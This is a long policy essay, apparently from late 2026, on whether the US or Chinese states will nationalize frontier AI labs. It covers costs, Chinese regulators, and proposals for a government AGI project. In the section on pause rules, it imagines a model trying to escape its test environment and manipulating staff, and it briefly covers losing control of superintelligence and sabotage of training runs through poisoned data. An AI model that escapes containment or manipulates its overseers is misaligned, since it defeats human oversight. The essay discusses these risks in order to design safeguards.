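| Exit approvals, 2026 | Unspecified agencies | Police, and whoever writes the list | Unnamed sources, plus published exit rules |
| Manus order, April 2026 | NDRC | Economic planners | Official order |
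| Approval for American investment | Unspecified authorities | Probably economic planners | Second-hand report |
| Pressure against Nvidia chips, 2025 | CAC | Internet regulator | Public summons, then unnamed sources |
| Model export draft, October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries | Commerce ministry | Published draft |

In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, which cites Gizmodo.

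China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, clearly wants tighter control. It has warned that AI could threaten party rule by producing persuasive, human-sounding comments on an industrial scale (Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). In September its minister, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026), which suggests that he does not yet run one. Treating leaks as national-security crimes would give his investigators grounds to investigate the companies, but so far that idea is known only from one unnamed participant in the summer talks.

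The military's role is harder to judge. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and noted that Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the NSA. But on 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of firms it believes support the Chinese military. American law defines such firms broadly enough to include many that the military does not direct, so the listing is weak evidence of military control. A lack of contracts is also weak evidence that the Chinese army isn't using a company's models, since it can download DeepSeek's weights like anyone else.

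On the public record, the party controls AI developers through civilian ministries, and security agencies have not taken them over. This is less reassuring than it would be in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a government regulator and the office of a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. If Xi decided to give the Ministry of State Security a veto over new models, no elected legislature could block him, and a company could hardly sue, as Anthropic did in two courts. Observers might not learn of the change until much later, if at all.

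### Private companies and open models

The leading developers remain private-sector companies. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund, and these firms compete with one another for users and engineers. Nothing publicly known resembles the single state-backed collective that China builds in the scenario *AI 2027*.

The companies also still publish the weights of strong models, which a government intent on hoarding AI would have stopped. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Beijing could have blocked DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently found the risk acceptable. He does not expect fear of dissidents to prompt a crackdown, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and the police could trace anyone who tried to reach large numbers of people. He thinks a model that threatened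 Chinese computer networks might prompt one. American and British government testers rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind those of the leading models, so officials may not yet have had to decide whether to block such a model.

Free, open models also suit the state because they put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut American companies' prices. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the world should "encourage open source and openness", and in the same speech he called for security and measures against loss of control. Open releases therefore happen because the ministries choose not to stop them, and they aren't evidence that companies could publish against the party's wishes.

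A full state takeover could make the firms less useful. The Cairo Review argues that researchers might leave a nationalized lab, which would answer to bureaucrats instead of customers. The Review expects harsher measures only in conditions such as a war over Taiwan, a lab that resisted official guidance after becoming indispensable, or an American breakthrough that China could not match. Even then, it expects the state to tighten licenses and issue direct instructions before seizing a firm.

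### Does each side's tightening trigger the other's?

The Cairo Review warns more broadly that the US and Chinese governments each treat the other's controls on AI developers as proof of militarization and respond by tightening their own. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state, while American analysts see Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. If this account is right, a takeover in one country would make a takeover in the other more likely.

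The best evidence that Beijing tightens control in response to American actions is that it sometimes responds to them openly. In 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a say in any sale. In June 2026 the foreign ministry condemned the Pentagon's new 1260H list and promised "necessary measures". CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) reports that two weeks later China cut ten American companies off from controlled exports and barred government buyers from purchasing the products of 46. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) treats these measures as a response to the list, and the timing supports that. But they punished American firms, mostly in defense, drones and rare earths, and gave Beijing no new power over its own AI developers.

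The measures that tightened control at home fit the theory less well. Regulators began reviewing Manus in January 2026, before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, the release of Mythos Preview and the June export order. The travel advice of March 2025 followed DeepSeek's success, which gave China valuable technology to protect. In both cases officials feared that American companies would buy Chinese technology or hire away the people who develop it, and they would probably have feared this even if Washington had imposed no controls.

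The October draft is a mixed case. *Китай предлагает ввести экспортные ограничения на ИИ-модели* (2026) cites Reuters' interpretation that the draft responds to years of American limits on chips. The commerce ministry says the draft targets no country, but governments usually say this. Two of Reuters' sources for the July story said officials were deeply worried about Mythos because it could exploit software flaws and Washington might use it against China. Those worries concerned an American model rather than American controls, though the June order may have confirmed that Washington saw such models as strategic. The draft's computing threshold is the same as the one in Biden's 2023 order, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. China was at least partly copying an American rule, which it could have done because the rule was useful, without feeling threatened by it.

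The timing also makes simple retaliation a less likely explanation, because the draft came three weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was showing that steadier relations did not mean it would "stand still" (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

There is less evidence for the American half of the cycle, in which China's control of its AI companies prompts tighter American control. Fear of China is evident in the American measures, from the suspicions about a South Korean customer of Anthropic to the November rule on chips in foreign data centers, but officials were reacting to what China might steal, buy or build. No account of the June order or the NSA's testing program cites China's control of its own companies as a cause. The two governments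 could also be tightening control at the same time because both face models that can break into computers.

The order of events alone can't show whether one government's controls caused the other's, because both act so often that nearly every measure follows a hostile one from the other side. Internal documents naming the other country's controls as the reason would be better evidence, but neither government has published any. For now, the available evidence supports a weaker claim, that American pressure gives Chinese officials another reason, and a convenient public argument, for controls many of them already wanted.

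## Why security agencies may not take over

At the end of November 2026, no American security agency had standing power to overrule an AI company, though the forecasts still have two years to come true. Several writers expect no takeover in that time. Some of them accept nearly all of Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology but think the agencies will mostly remain customers of AI companies.

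### Tabarrok and the missing Manhattan Projects

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok answered *Situational Awareness* within weeks, in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024). He grants that investment in AI will grow enormously and produce AGI, and that armies will need AGI. But he argues that the same premises would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread fast, gave its owners a huge advantage and went into every tank and missile, yet private companies developed it and still produce most of it. He claims that the government is also a "mere customer" for explosives, steel, computing and the internet.

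Tabarrok argues that the military can leave the early steps of production open and guard only the last few. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a spy who knows everything about power stations still can't build one. He expects the same for AI because, by Aschenbrenner's own account, raw models are "hobbled" until somebody adds tools and context. GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of a set of real programming problems, while the coding agent Devin, which adds software to a model, solved 14 to 23 percent. If the added software matters that much, an army can rent the same model as everyone else and keep only its own additions secret.

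The history only partly supports his examples. Steel and electricity mostly fit, although during the Second World War the government built and owned a large steelworks at Geneva, Utah, which it sold to U.S. Steel in 1946. Explosives are a poor example. Mining companies buy theirs from private makers, but most American military high explosive comes from a plant in Tennessee that the Army still owns and a contractor runs. Computing and the internet both began with military money. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the Defense Department funded the internet's forerunner, the Arpanet, and ran it for years before civilians took over.

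The government was often much more than a customer, especially early on or in wartime. But it usually kept the specialized part of the industry for itself and left the rest alone. It never sequestered the country's electrical engineers, which is the most important part of Tabarrok's argument.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that a thief could copy the most valuable part of an AI company onto a few disks, which is impossible with a power grid. Aaron Scher, replying under Tabarrok's essay, thought the government would want to restrict both the model and the software around it, with tighter restrictions on whichever was more expensive or easier to control. That could well be the training of the model, because advanced chips are scarce and concentrated.

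Events since 2024 support each of them in part. The NSA and the Pentagon have put commercial models on classified networks, as Tabarrok would expect. But Fable 5, the model that alarmed officials in June 2026, was available to anyone through a website, with no secret last step. His argument probably holds for logistics or intelligence analysis, where a model's usefulness depends on the agency's own data. It holds much less well for hacking, because a model that can find software flaws is dangerous almost as soon as its training ends.

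### Could officials run a frontier lab?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that the state lacks the organizational capacity for a takeover. The simplest obstacle is pay. A Vanderbilt University paper, *National Security Case for AI* (2024), argued that the government should build its own AI, partly to keep ahead of China. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that "more affordable mission-driven staff" do not exist in AI, because taxpayers would not consider the people at Meta or OpenAI affordable. The gap between government and industry pay has since widened. At Anthropic's IPO price, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together held stock worth nearly $150 billion.

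Political interference could damage a state-run AI effort as much as low pay could. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that companies under state control would focus on pleasing politicians, and cites OECD reports that found politically motivated interference in state-owned firms. The quick removal of the AI testing center's new director in April 2026 was a small example of this problem.

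The usual reply to the capacity argument is that the state can hire companies to do what it can't do itself, as the Manhattan Project did with DuPont. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by the blogger jhallard, points out that AI labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, turbines and grid connections, and that governments have often steered such industries by making the work they wanted profitable. The capacity argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a government could own a lab and replace its managers, but a weaker reason to doubt the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects.

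A shortage of experts in government is also weaker evidence against a takeover than it seems, because governments often attempt things they do badly. In June 2026 a few officials took two leading models offline with a letter, which did not require the ability to build one. Deciding every week what a lab should build next would take far more expertise, so a shortage of experts would be a problem there.

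### What agencies can get without a takeover

Security agencies want to use the best models and to know early what those models can do. Agencies can get access through contracts and learn about new capabilities through the voluntary testing program. An agency that took over a company would also take on its lawsuits and angry customers, and would be blamed for its next model's failures. As long as several companies sell models of similar strength, an agency can turn to a competitor when one refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic.

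Security agencies can get AI models by contract from competing companies. This is probably the best reason to expect no takeover in ordinary circumstances, but it depends on conditions that could change. If one company pulled far ahead and refused to work with the agencies, they would have no equivalent supplier. Contracts also do little to keep China from obtaining a model. The Pentagon can require guards and vetted staff in an agreement, but a company that would rather spend the money on chips can decline to sign. The theft of a leading model's weights would quickly make contracts look inadequate.

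### What OpenAI and Anthropic would cost

The government must pay for what it takes, so a court would not uphold Ackerman's suggestion that the owners get "$20 and bus fare." A realistic price has been easier to estimate since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which fits the offering price of $83 a share. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued it at about $2 trillion, which fits the opening price of $111.50. The stock soon fell to around $99, which implies about $1.8 trillion.

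OpenAI has no public share price, but investors who put in $11 billion in early November valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Buying both companies would therefore cost about $3 trillion. The table compares that with the defense budget and with the Manhattan Project, which by a common estimate took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year.

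| Yardstick | Approximate size | What $3 trillion amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| US defense budget, fiscal 2026 | $1 trillion a year | 3 years of the budget |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, applied to today's economy | $130 billion a year | 23 years at peak spending |
| US GDP | $32 trillion | Just over 9 percent |

The Manhattan Project was much cheaper partly because the government had no shareholders to buy out. A purchase today would also mean taking on the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, and it would leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands.

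Three trillion dollars is still not impossible, since Congress appropriated a larger share of GDP in 2020 in response to Covid. If the government paid a fair price and kept selling Claude and ChatGPT to businesses, it would own shares worth roughly what it had spent. Its loss would be whatever value the takeover destroyed, which depends on the reason for the takeover. Most of the $3 trillion reflects expected sales to ordinary customers. A takeover for secrecy would therefore be the most expensive kind, because withdrawing the models from the market to keep them from China would wipe out much of that value.

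The price of AI companies could also fall. Before investors cooled on AI, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg, or $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would use a crash to bring OpenAI and Anthropic into public ownership, which they want for democratic reasons. Their essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that both companies were founded to protect the public from corporate AI and ended up serving investors. The Treasury would probably run the rescue in a crash, as it did with the banks in 2008, so cheap shares would make state ownership more likely without making a Pentagon takeover much more likely.

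In any case, the cost of compensation mainly stands in the way of outright ownership, which few of the forecasters expect.

### Researchers who leave and models anyone can download

Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, a large share of them Chinese, and the government normally gives security clearances only to Americans. A lab that worked under military secrecy would have to take these people off secret work or lose them. Those who left would take their knowledge of training methods with them, possibly to a Chinese competitor, so a takeover meant to protect secrets could expose more of them than spying would.

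The Manhattan Project bent its security rules to employ foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen, technically an enemy alien, when the United States entered the war. A year later he ran the first nuclear reactor, and he became an American only in 1944. The same openness let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. But refugee physicists in 1942 had few other places to go, whereas AI researchers in 2026 can choose among employers in several countries. Officials could lose fewer of them by offering quick citizenship, or by applying the strict rules only to the few hundred people whom Aschenbrenner would move to a secure site. Even so, losing a small part of such a team could delay its work by months.

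Open models also make secrecy less useful. Suppose a new AI capability alarms officials, and a takeover would take a year to arrange. If open models gain the same capability after nine months, anyone will be able to download it before the agencies are in charge. Officials who expected this might work on defense instead, as the NSA did with encryption in December 2026.

In Aschenbrenner's theory, if AI can speed up its own development, a nine-month lead over open models might contain years of ordinary progress, so the newest model is the one worth guarding. The lag also varies by ability, and Chinese open models are still well behind the leaders at hacking. Open models therefore weaken the case for taking over a lab to hide one particular skill, but they do little to weaken the case for a takeover if officials believe the leader is about to gain a permanent lead.

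### A president against regulation and a new Congress

Trump opposes new rules for AI, and from January 2027 he will face a Democratic Congress. A law creating The Project would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, as major bills generally do (Hindustan Times, *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*, 2026), and the Democrats have 56. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump has promised to veto bills from the new majority. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

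This deadlock is likely to last through the end of 2028, which covers the rest of Aschenbrenner's window. It blocks a civilian regulator as effectively as a military project, so it mostly protects the current arrangement. The new committees can do more by asking questions than by legislating. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects closer oversight, enforced by subpoenas. AP names Hegseth among the possible targets. He pushed hardest against an AI company in 2026 and may spend much of 2027 preparing testimony.

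The political argument is good evidence against a takeover by legislation but only fair evidence against one by executive action, because Trump's dislike of regulation has not stopped him from using power. His administration took Fable 5 off the market without a new law and pressed Nvidia's board over its chief executive, apparently without any order. A president who likes deals more than rules may prefer an informal arrangement with one AI company to a statute, and Congress would learn of it late. An emergency could also bring Republicans and Democrats together, as the attacks of September 2001 did.

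### Government shareholdings

The administration could also gain influence over AI companies by owning part of them. In early June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that White House officials had discussed this with Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, perhaps to a fund that paid dividends to households. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) puts the stake OpenAI reportedly discussed at 5 percent, worth about $62 billion at the company's November valuation.

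Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through a tax on their stock. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart". The Cato Institute (2026) thinks their motives differ, with Sanders wanting redistribution and control and Trump wanting deals and public support. It thinks Sanders's plan raises the clearest legal concerns. A tax normally requires no compensation, but a court might treat a levy of half the shares in a handful of companies as a seizure rather than a tax.

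The US government already holds stakes in companies in other industries. The Cato Institute puts the number at 20, including Intel, IBM and the mining company MP Materials, though that estimate is contested (Fortune, 2026). The count includes warrants (rights to buy shares later) and golden shares. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing firms about $2 billion in exchange for shares. The government would get about 1 percent of one of them, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

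Economic officials are in charge of most of these deals, with Commerce handling Intel and the quantum firms. The exception is MP Materials, which makes rare-earth magnets used in missiles and fighter jets. The Defense Department bought shares in the company in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. So the Pentagon can invest in a supplier it depends on, and an AI company could become that kind of supplier.

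The plans for AI look more like Commerce's deals, or like a state pension fund. Kalash suggests that the government hold non-voting shares in a separate fund, which would give it money but no say in the companies. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, adds that the Treasury already shares in companies' fortunes through the corporate tax, since a loss this year reduces the tax a company owes later. A stake that brings neither votes nor much new financial exposure would do little to give the government control.

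If a public fund held shares in AI companies and paid households a dividend from the profits, millions of voters would have a reason to want Claude and ChatGPT to stay on sale. An NSA director who kept the best model secret would reduce those dividends. Companies may expect similar protection for themselves. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that firms would accept government shareholders because they expect favorable policies worth more than the stock. Government shareholdings probably make a takeover by security agencies less likely, unless the Pentagon holds the shares or they give the government a veto.

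### What executives and lawyers expect

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, thought the industry was inviting nationalization by threatening white-collar jobs while snubbing the military, and Elon Musk agreed, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Fortune (2026) reports that by June Karp was telling other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Neither Altman nor Karp gave a probability or a date in these remarks, and both have something to gain. Altman wants investors to stay calm, and Karp sells software to the military and thinks his rivals should court it.

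In *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (The Atlantic, April 2026), Wong and Shroff report that lawyers they consulted saw constitutional obstacles to full nationalization, above all the duty to compensate owners. But the article describes a softer version as already under way, through military contracts and officials working inside the labs. It also notes that several senators had proposed bills telling federal agencies to explore "potential nationalization".

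Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "nationalization". Kalash considers the seizure of a lab unlikely in most democracies, yet he writes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun", because he counts subsidies, government purchases and export controls as nationalization. Altman seems to mean a state-run AGI project. Both could be right about 2028, and readers still could not infer from either forecast whether the NSA will be able to stop a release by then.

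## Would a government-run project be desirable?

Most people who want a government AGI project share Aschenbrenner's fear that private companies can't protect superintelligence from China. Their proposals differ in how much of the work the state would do, and under the most famous one it would do less than the name suggests.

### What the proposals ask for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose stated purpose was "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The measures it listed were milder than that wording suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies the top priority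 rating under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon would become a very large customer whose orders came first, but the labs would not have to merge or move their researchers to a secure site.

The Commission gave little argument for the idea. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is a reason to want American companies to lead, but it doesn't explain why a state program would help them lead.

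*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces veterans. The Harrises think a government project would have to delay China's progress and secure American research against theft before pursuing a superintelligence that people can control. They argue that if China can copy each advance, faster American research only speeds up China too.

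The Harrises think the Energy Department would be the most likely owner, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. The NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command would support it. Most of the specialists they consulted doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research day to day, so companies would do the research while officials supervised security and the chain of command. Private investors would keep some of the profits, since the government could hardly pay for everything. The big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

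The Harrises also say the project can be secure only if it works from the first day with intelligence teams that disrupt Chinese AI programs. The security agencies would therefore do much more than protect its facilities, even with the Energy Department in charge.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where AI models would speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials. It did not merge any AI companies or give officials power over their releases. The department is hard to classify as civilian or military because it also looks after the country's nuclear warheads. But the Genesis Mission makes it a user of AI and a partner of the companies, so the order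 is only weak evidence that a government AGI project is coming.

### How a project could stop itself

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who wrote *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants the leaders of any such project to keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, to stay willing to give up the race if they can't do it safely, and to plan from the start for what they would do with AGI. She proposes seven safety features:

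- regular reports on dangerous abilities, with protected channels for staff who disagree
- rules for pausing the work
- a civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a division that follows rival states and prepares for crises such as stolen model weights
- research on ways to verify an international agreement
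- limits on how much research AI systems may do by themselves

The pause rules are the most developed. Suppose a junior engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. She tells a designated colleague, who has had no contact with the model and so can't have been manipulated by it. He stops the training run. She must then justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team, perhaps within an hour, and if they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official.

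To resume after a pause, the technical team would have to give the board a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins and before staff start using the model, and would need a supermajority to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Pauses would slow a project whose founders would probably want to win a race.

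### Would one project keep its secrets better?

The Harrises' best argument is about theft. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In November 2024 the Harrises toured a data center that had cost about $2 billion with former special forces soldiers. One soldier thought a strike costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months.

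Some security weaknesses in data centers are cheap to fix, but others are not. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers. These chips keep working when the server is off, and a spy who controlled them could get deep into a data center. Teams that have studied the problem have so far concluded that existing data centers cannot be upgraded to resist a determined state.

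Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and the Harrises blacked out many of the technical details, so outsiders can't check it. No theft of a leading model's weights has become public. Still, Chinese intelligence has very likely tried to steal them, and the case for government help with security is strong.

The case for merging the labs into a single project is weaker than the case for better security. Labs could harden their data centers without merging, and the Harrises want better security at the existing labs whether or not the government starts a project. A merger would leave fewer people and buildings to guard, but one well-placed spy could learn everything, and one successful attack could stop all the work.

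### Who would be in command?

Without a government project, a chief executive might control the most powerful technology. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. A government project would at least answer to an elected president, and Congress would control its budget. The Harrises would borrow from the rules for nuclear weapons, which require several people to approve a grave decision and give commanders only narrow authority to act alone.

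Whoever ran the project might be able to escape these checks. An AI that could defeat foreign armies could also help its controllers defeat their opponents at home, and the Harrises worry that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run alone but let only the board decide to resume it. This is sensible, but a president who already had a superintelligence might ignore the board, and a court could take months to intervene. Having several competing companies is a cruder check, because a president who wanted to misuse AI would have to persuade or coerce more than one of them.

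Secrecy would also shut out most of the people who now check what AI companies claim. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face and publish what it found, whereas the public might never hear of a similar accident inside a classified project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting dissenters take their case to a three-person panel through a representative who keeps their names secret, but the government's whistleblower office says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels. Dozens of people complained to the Harrises that some labs filter what they tell the government, so officials would probably learn more than they do now, though the public would learn less.

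### Would the project spend its lead on safety?

Suppose American companies are a year ahead of China, and three of them are within two months of one another. If one company stops for six months to study a worrying model, the other two pass it, so it probably won't stop for long. A single project could stop for six months and still be ahead of China. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could keep one set of safety limits. She points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor got ahead.

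This argument is attractive but depends on three conditions. The lead has to be real, so the project must first stop the spying. The lead also has to survive China's reaction, and the Harrises expect China to speed up its work and try to disrupt the American effort. The project's leaders must also be willing to give up some of the lead, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of being overtaken might make them accept some risk of catastrophe.

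The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb program, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed. Once a project has thousands of staff and a huge budget, people have reasons to continue it that have little to do with why it began.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, so companies can sometimes stop too. But a six-month pause would set a company back much more, and a single project could pause for that long more easily if its leaders wanted to.

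### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke, one of the two writers behind *Soft nationalization*, thinks the case for racing is also a case against it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept their opponents' assumptions and follow them through:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a very fast leap in ability, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. The AI must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
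2. States understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. If China did not understand it, the United States would have no one to race.
3. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished.
4. A very fast leap leaves little time to learn how to control the AI, and losing control of something stronger than every army would be a catastrophe.
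5. Even if people stayed in control, the few who commanded the AI would have the same advantage over their own country. An American victory might end the democracy that the project set out to defend.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger of war, and they reject all of them. China might not recognize the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centers would use too much power to go unnoticed, as everyone the Harrises asked agreed. Or China might think it was winning, but then the race would be so close that it left no time for safety. Spying wouldn't remove the danger either. If China can steal the research, the United States has no lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

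They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If the chance that China holds back is *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

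The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If American leaders thought that racing alone was worth 12 rather than 2, they would race no matter what China did. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational even though it might kill everyone. American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally terrible, they build it.

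An intermediate view is that AI will give a state a large military advantage, but not one that defeats nuclear weapons. A state that held this view would have a reason to race, and its rival would have much less reason to risk a war. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a strong reply to people who expect total dominance, as Aschenbrenner does, but a weaker one to officials who just want better drones and codebreaking than China has.

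The third step is also less certain than it looks. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and didn't do it, even though that threat was easier to see than an unfinished AI would be. Attacking American data centers would be much riskier, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A covert cyberattack seems more likely than a missile strike.

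### Would rivals sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country control over the others. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

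"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state could escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project. The state would start by spying on researchers. It might then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run, which is hard to detect because runs often go wrong anyway. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against other targets.

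The government could not easily shield its project. No defense can reliably protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An enemy could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders would remain a danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors also say that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

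Hendrycks and colleagues direct this argument at the Commission's proposal, which they picture as a compound in the American desert filled with chips the government has redirected there. This picture is closer to Aschenbrenner's Project than to the contracts the Commission asked for. A contract program would be less provocative, though Chinese officials who read the words "racing to and acquiring" might not care about the difference.

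The threat of sabotage is also an argument against any bid for dominance, public or private. China would have the same reason to attack a private company about to build superintelligence. The Harrises think sabotage is just as likely if development stays private, and a company would probably be easier to attack. So someone who fears sabotage might want the government to protect AI developers without announcing that it intends to win.

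Mutual sabotage may not keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as a possible default but finds it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better surveillance and cyber defenses could make quiet sabotage impossible. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

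Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty with inspections could work, since a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems optimistic in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence are training the models they sell, often in the same data centers. Inspectors would find it hard to tell a dangerous training run from one for a commercial product.

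### Several projects, an Apollo program or public ownership

In a December 2024 essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compared having one Western AI project with having several. They thought merging the projects would reduce racing between American companies but might intensify the race with China. A single project might be more secure, though China would also have more reason to break into it. Their clearest worry was that a single project would concentrate power, and they tentatively preferred several. Several companies can't easily stop together, however, so anyone who prefers several projects needs another way to slow down in an emergency, such as a regulator that could pause all of them at once.

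In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call for a large national program that is not secret. Their model is the Apollo program, which took about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project but was public and civilian. Their version would fund AI education, civilian uses such as health care, research that companies neglect, safety and security work, shared data, new power plants and careful diplomacy with China.

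One argument against a government-run project is that a country gains most by using a technology widely, and people won't use what they distrust. Nuclear power, for example, has by one count killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it never lost its association with the bomb. A secret military AI program might make people distrust AI in the same way.

The plan for a civilian program depends on AGI being a general-purpose technology like electricity. If the first superintelligence instead gives its owner control over everyone else, teaching small businesses to use AI will not help much. Apollo was a civilian program and still part of a race with the Soviet Union, so making an AI project civilian would not rule out a race.

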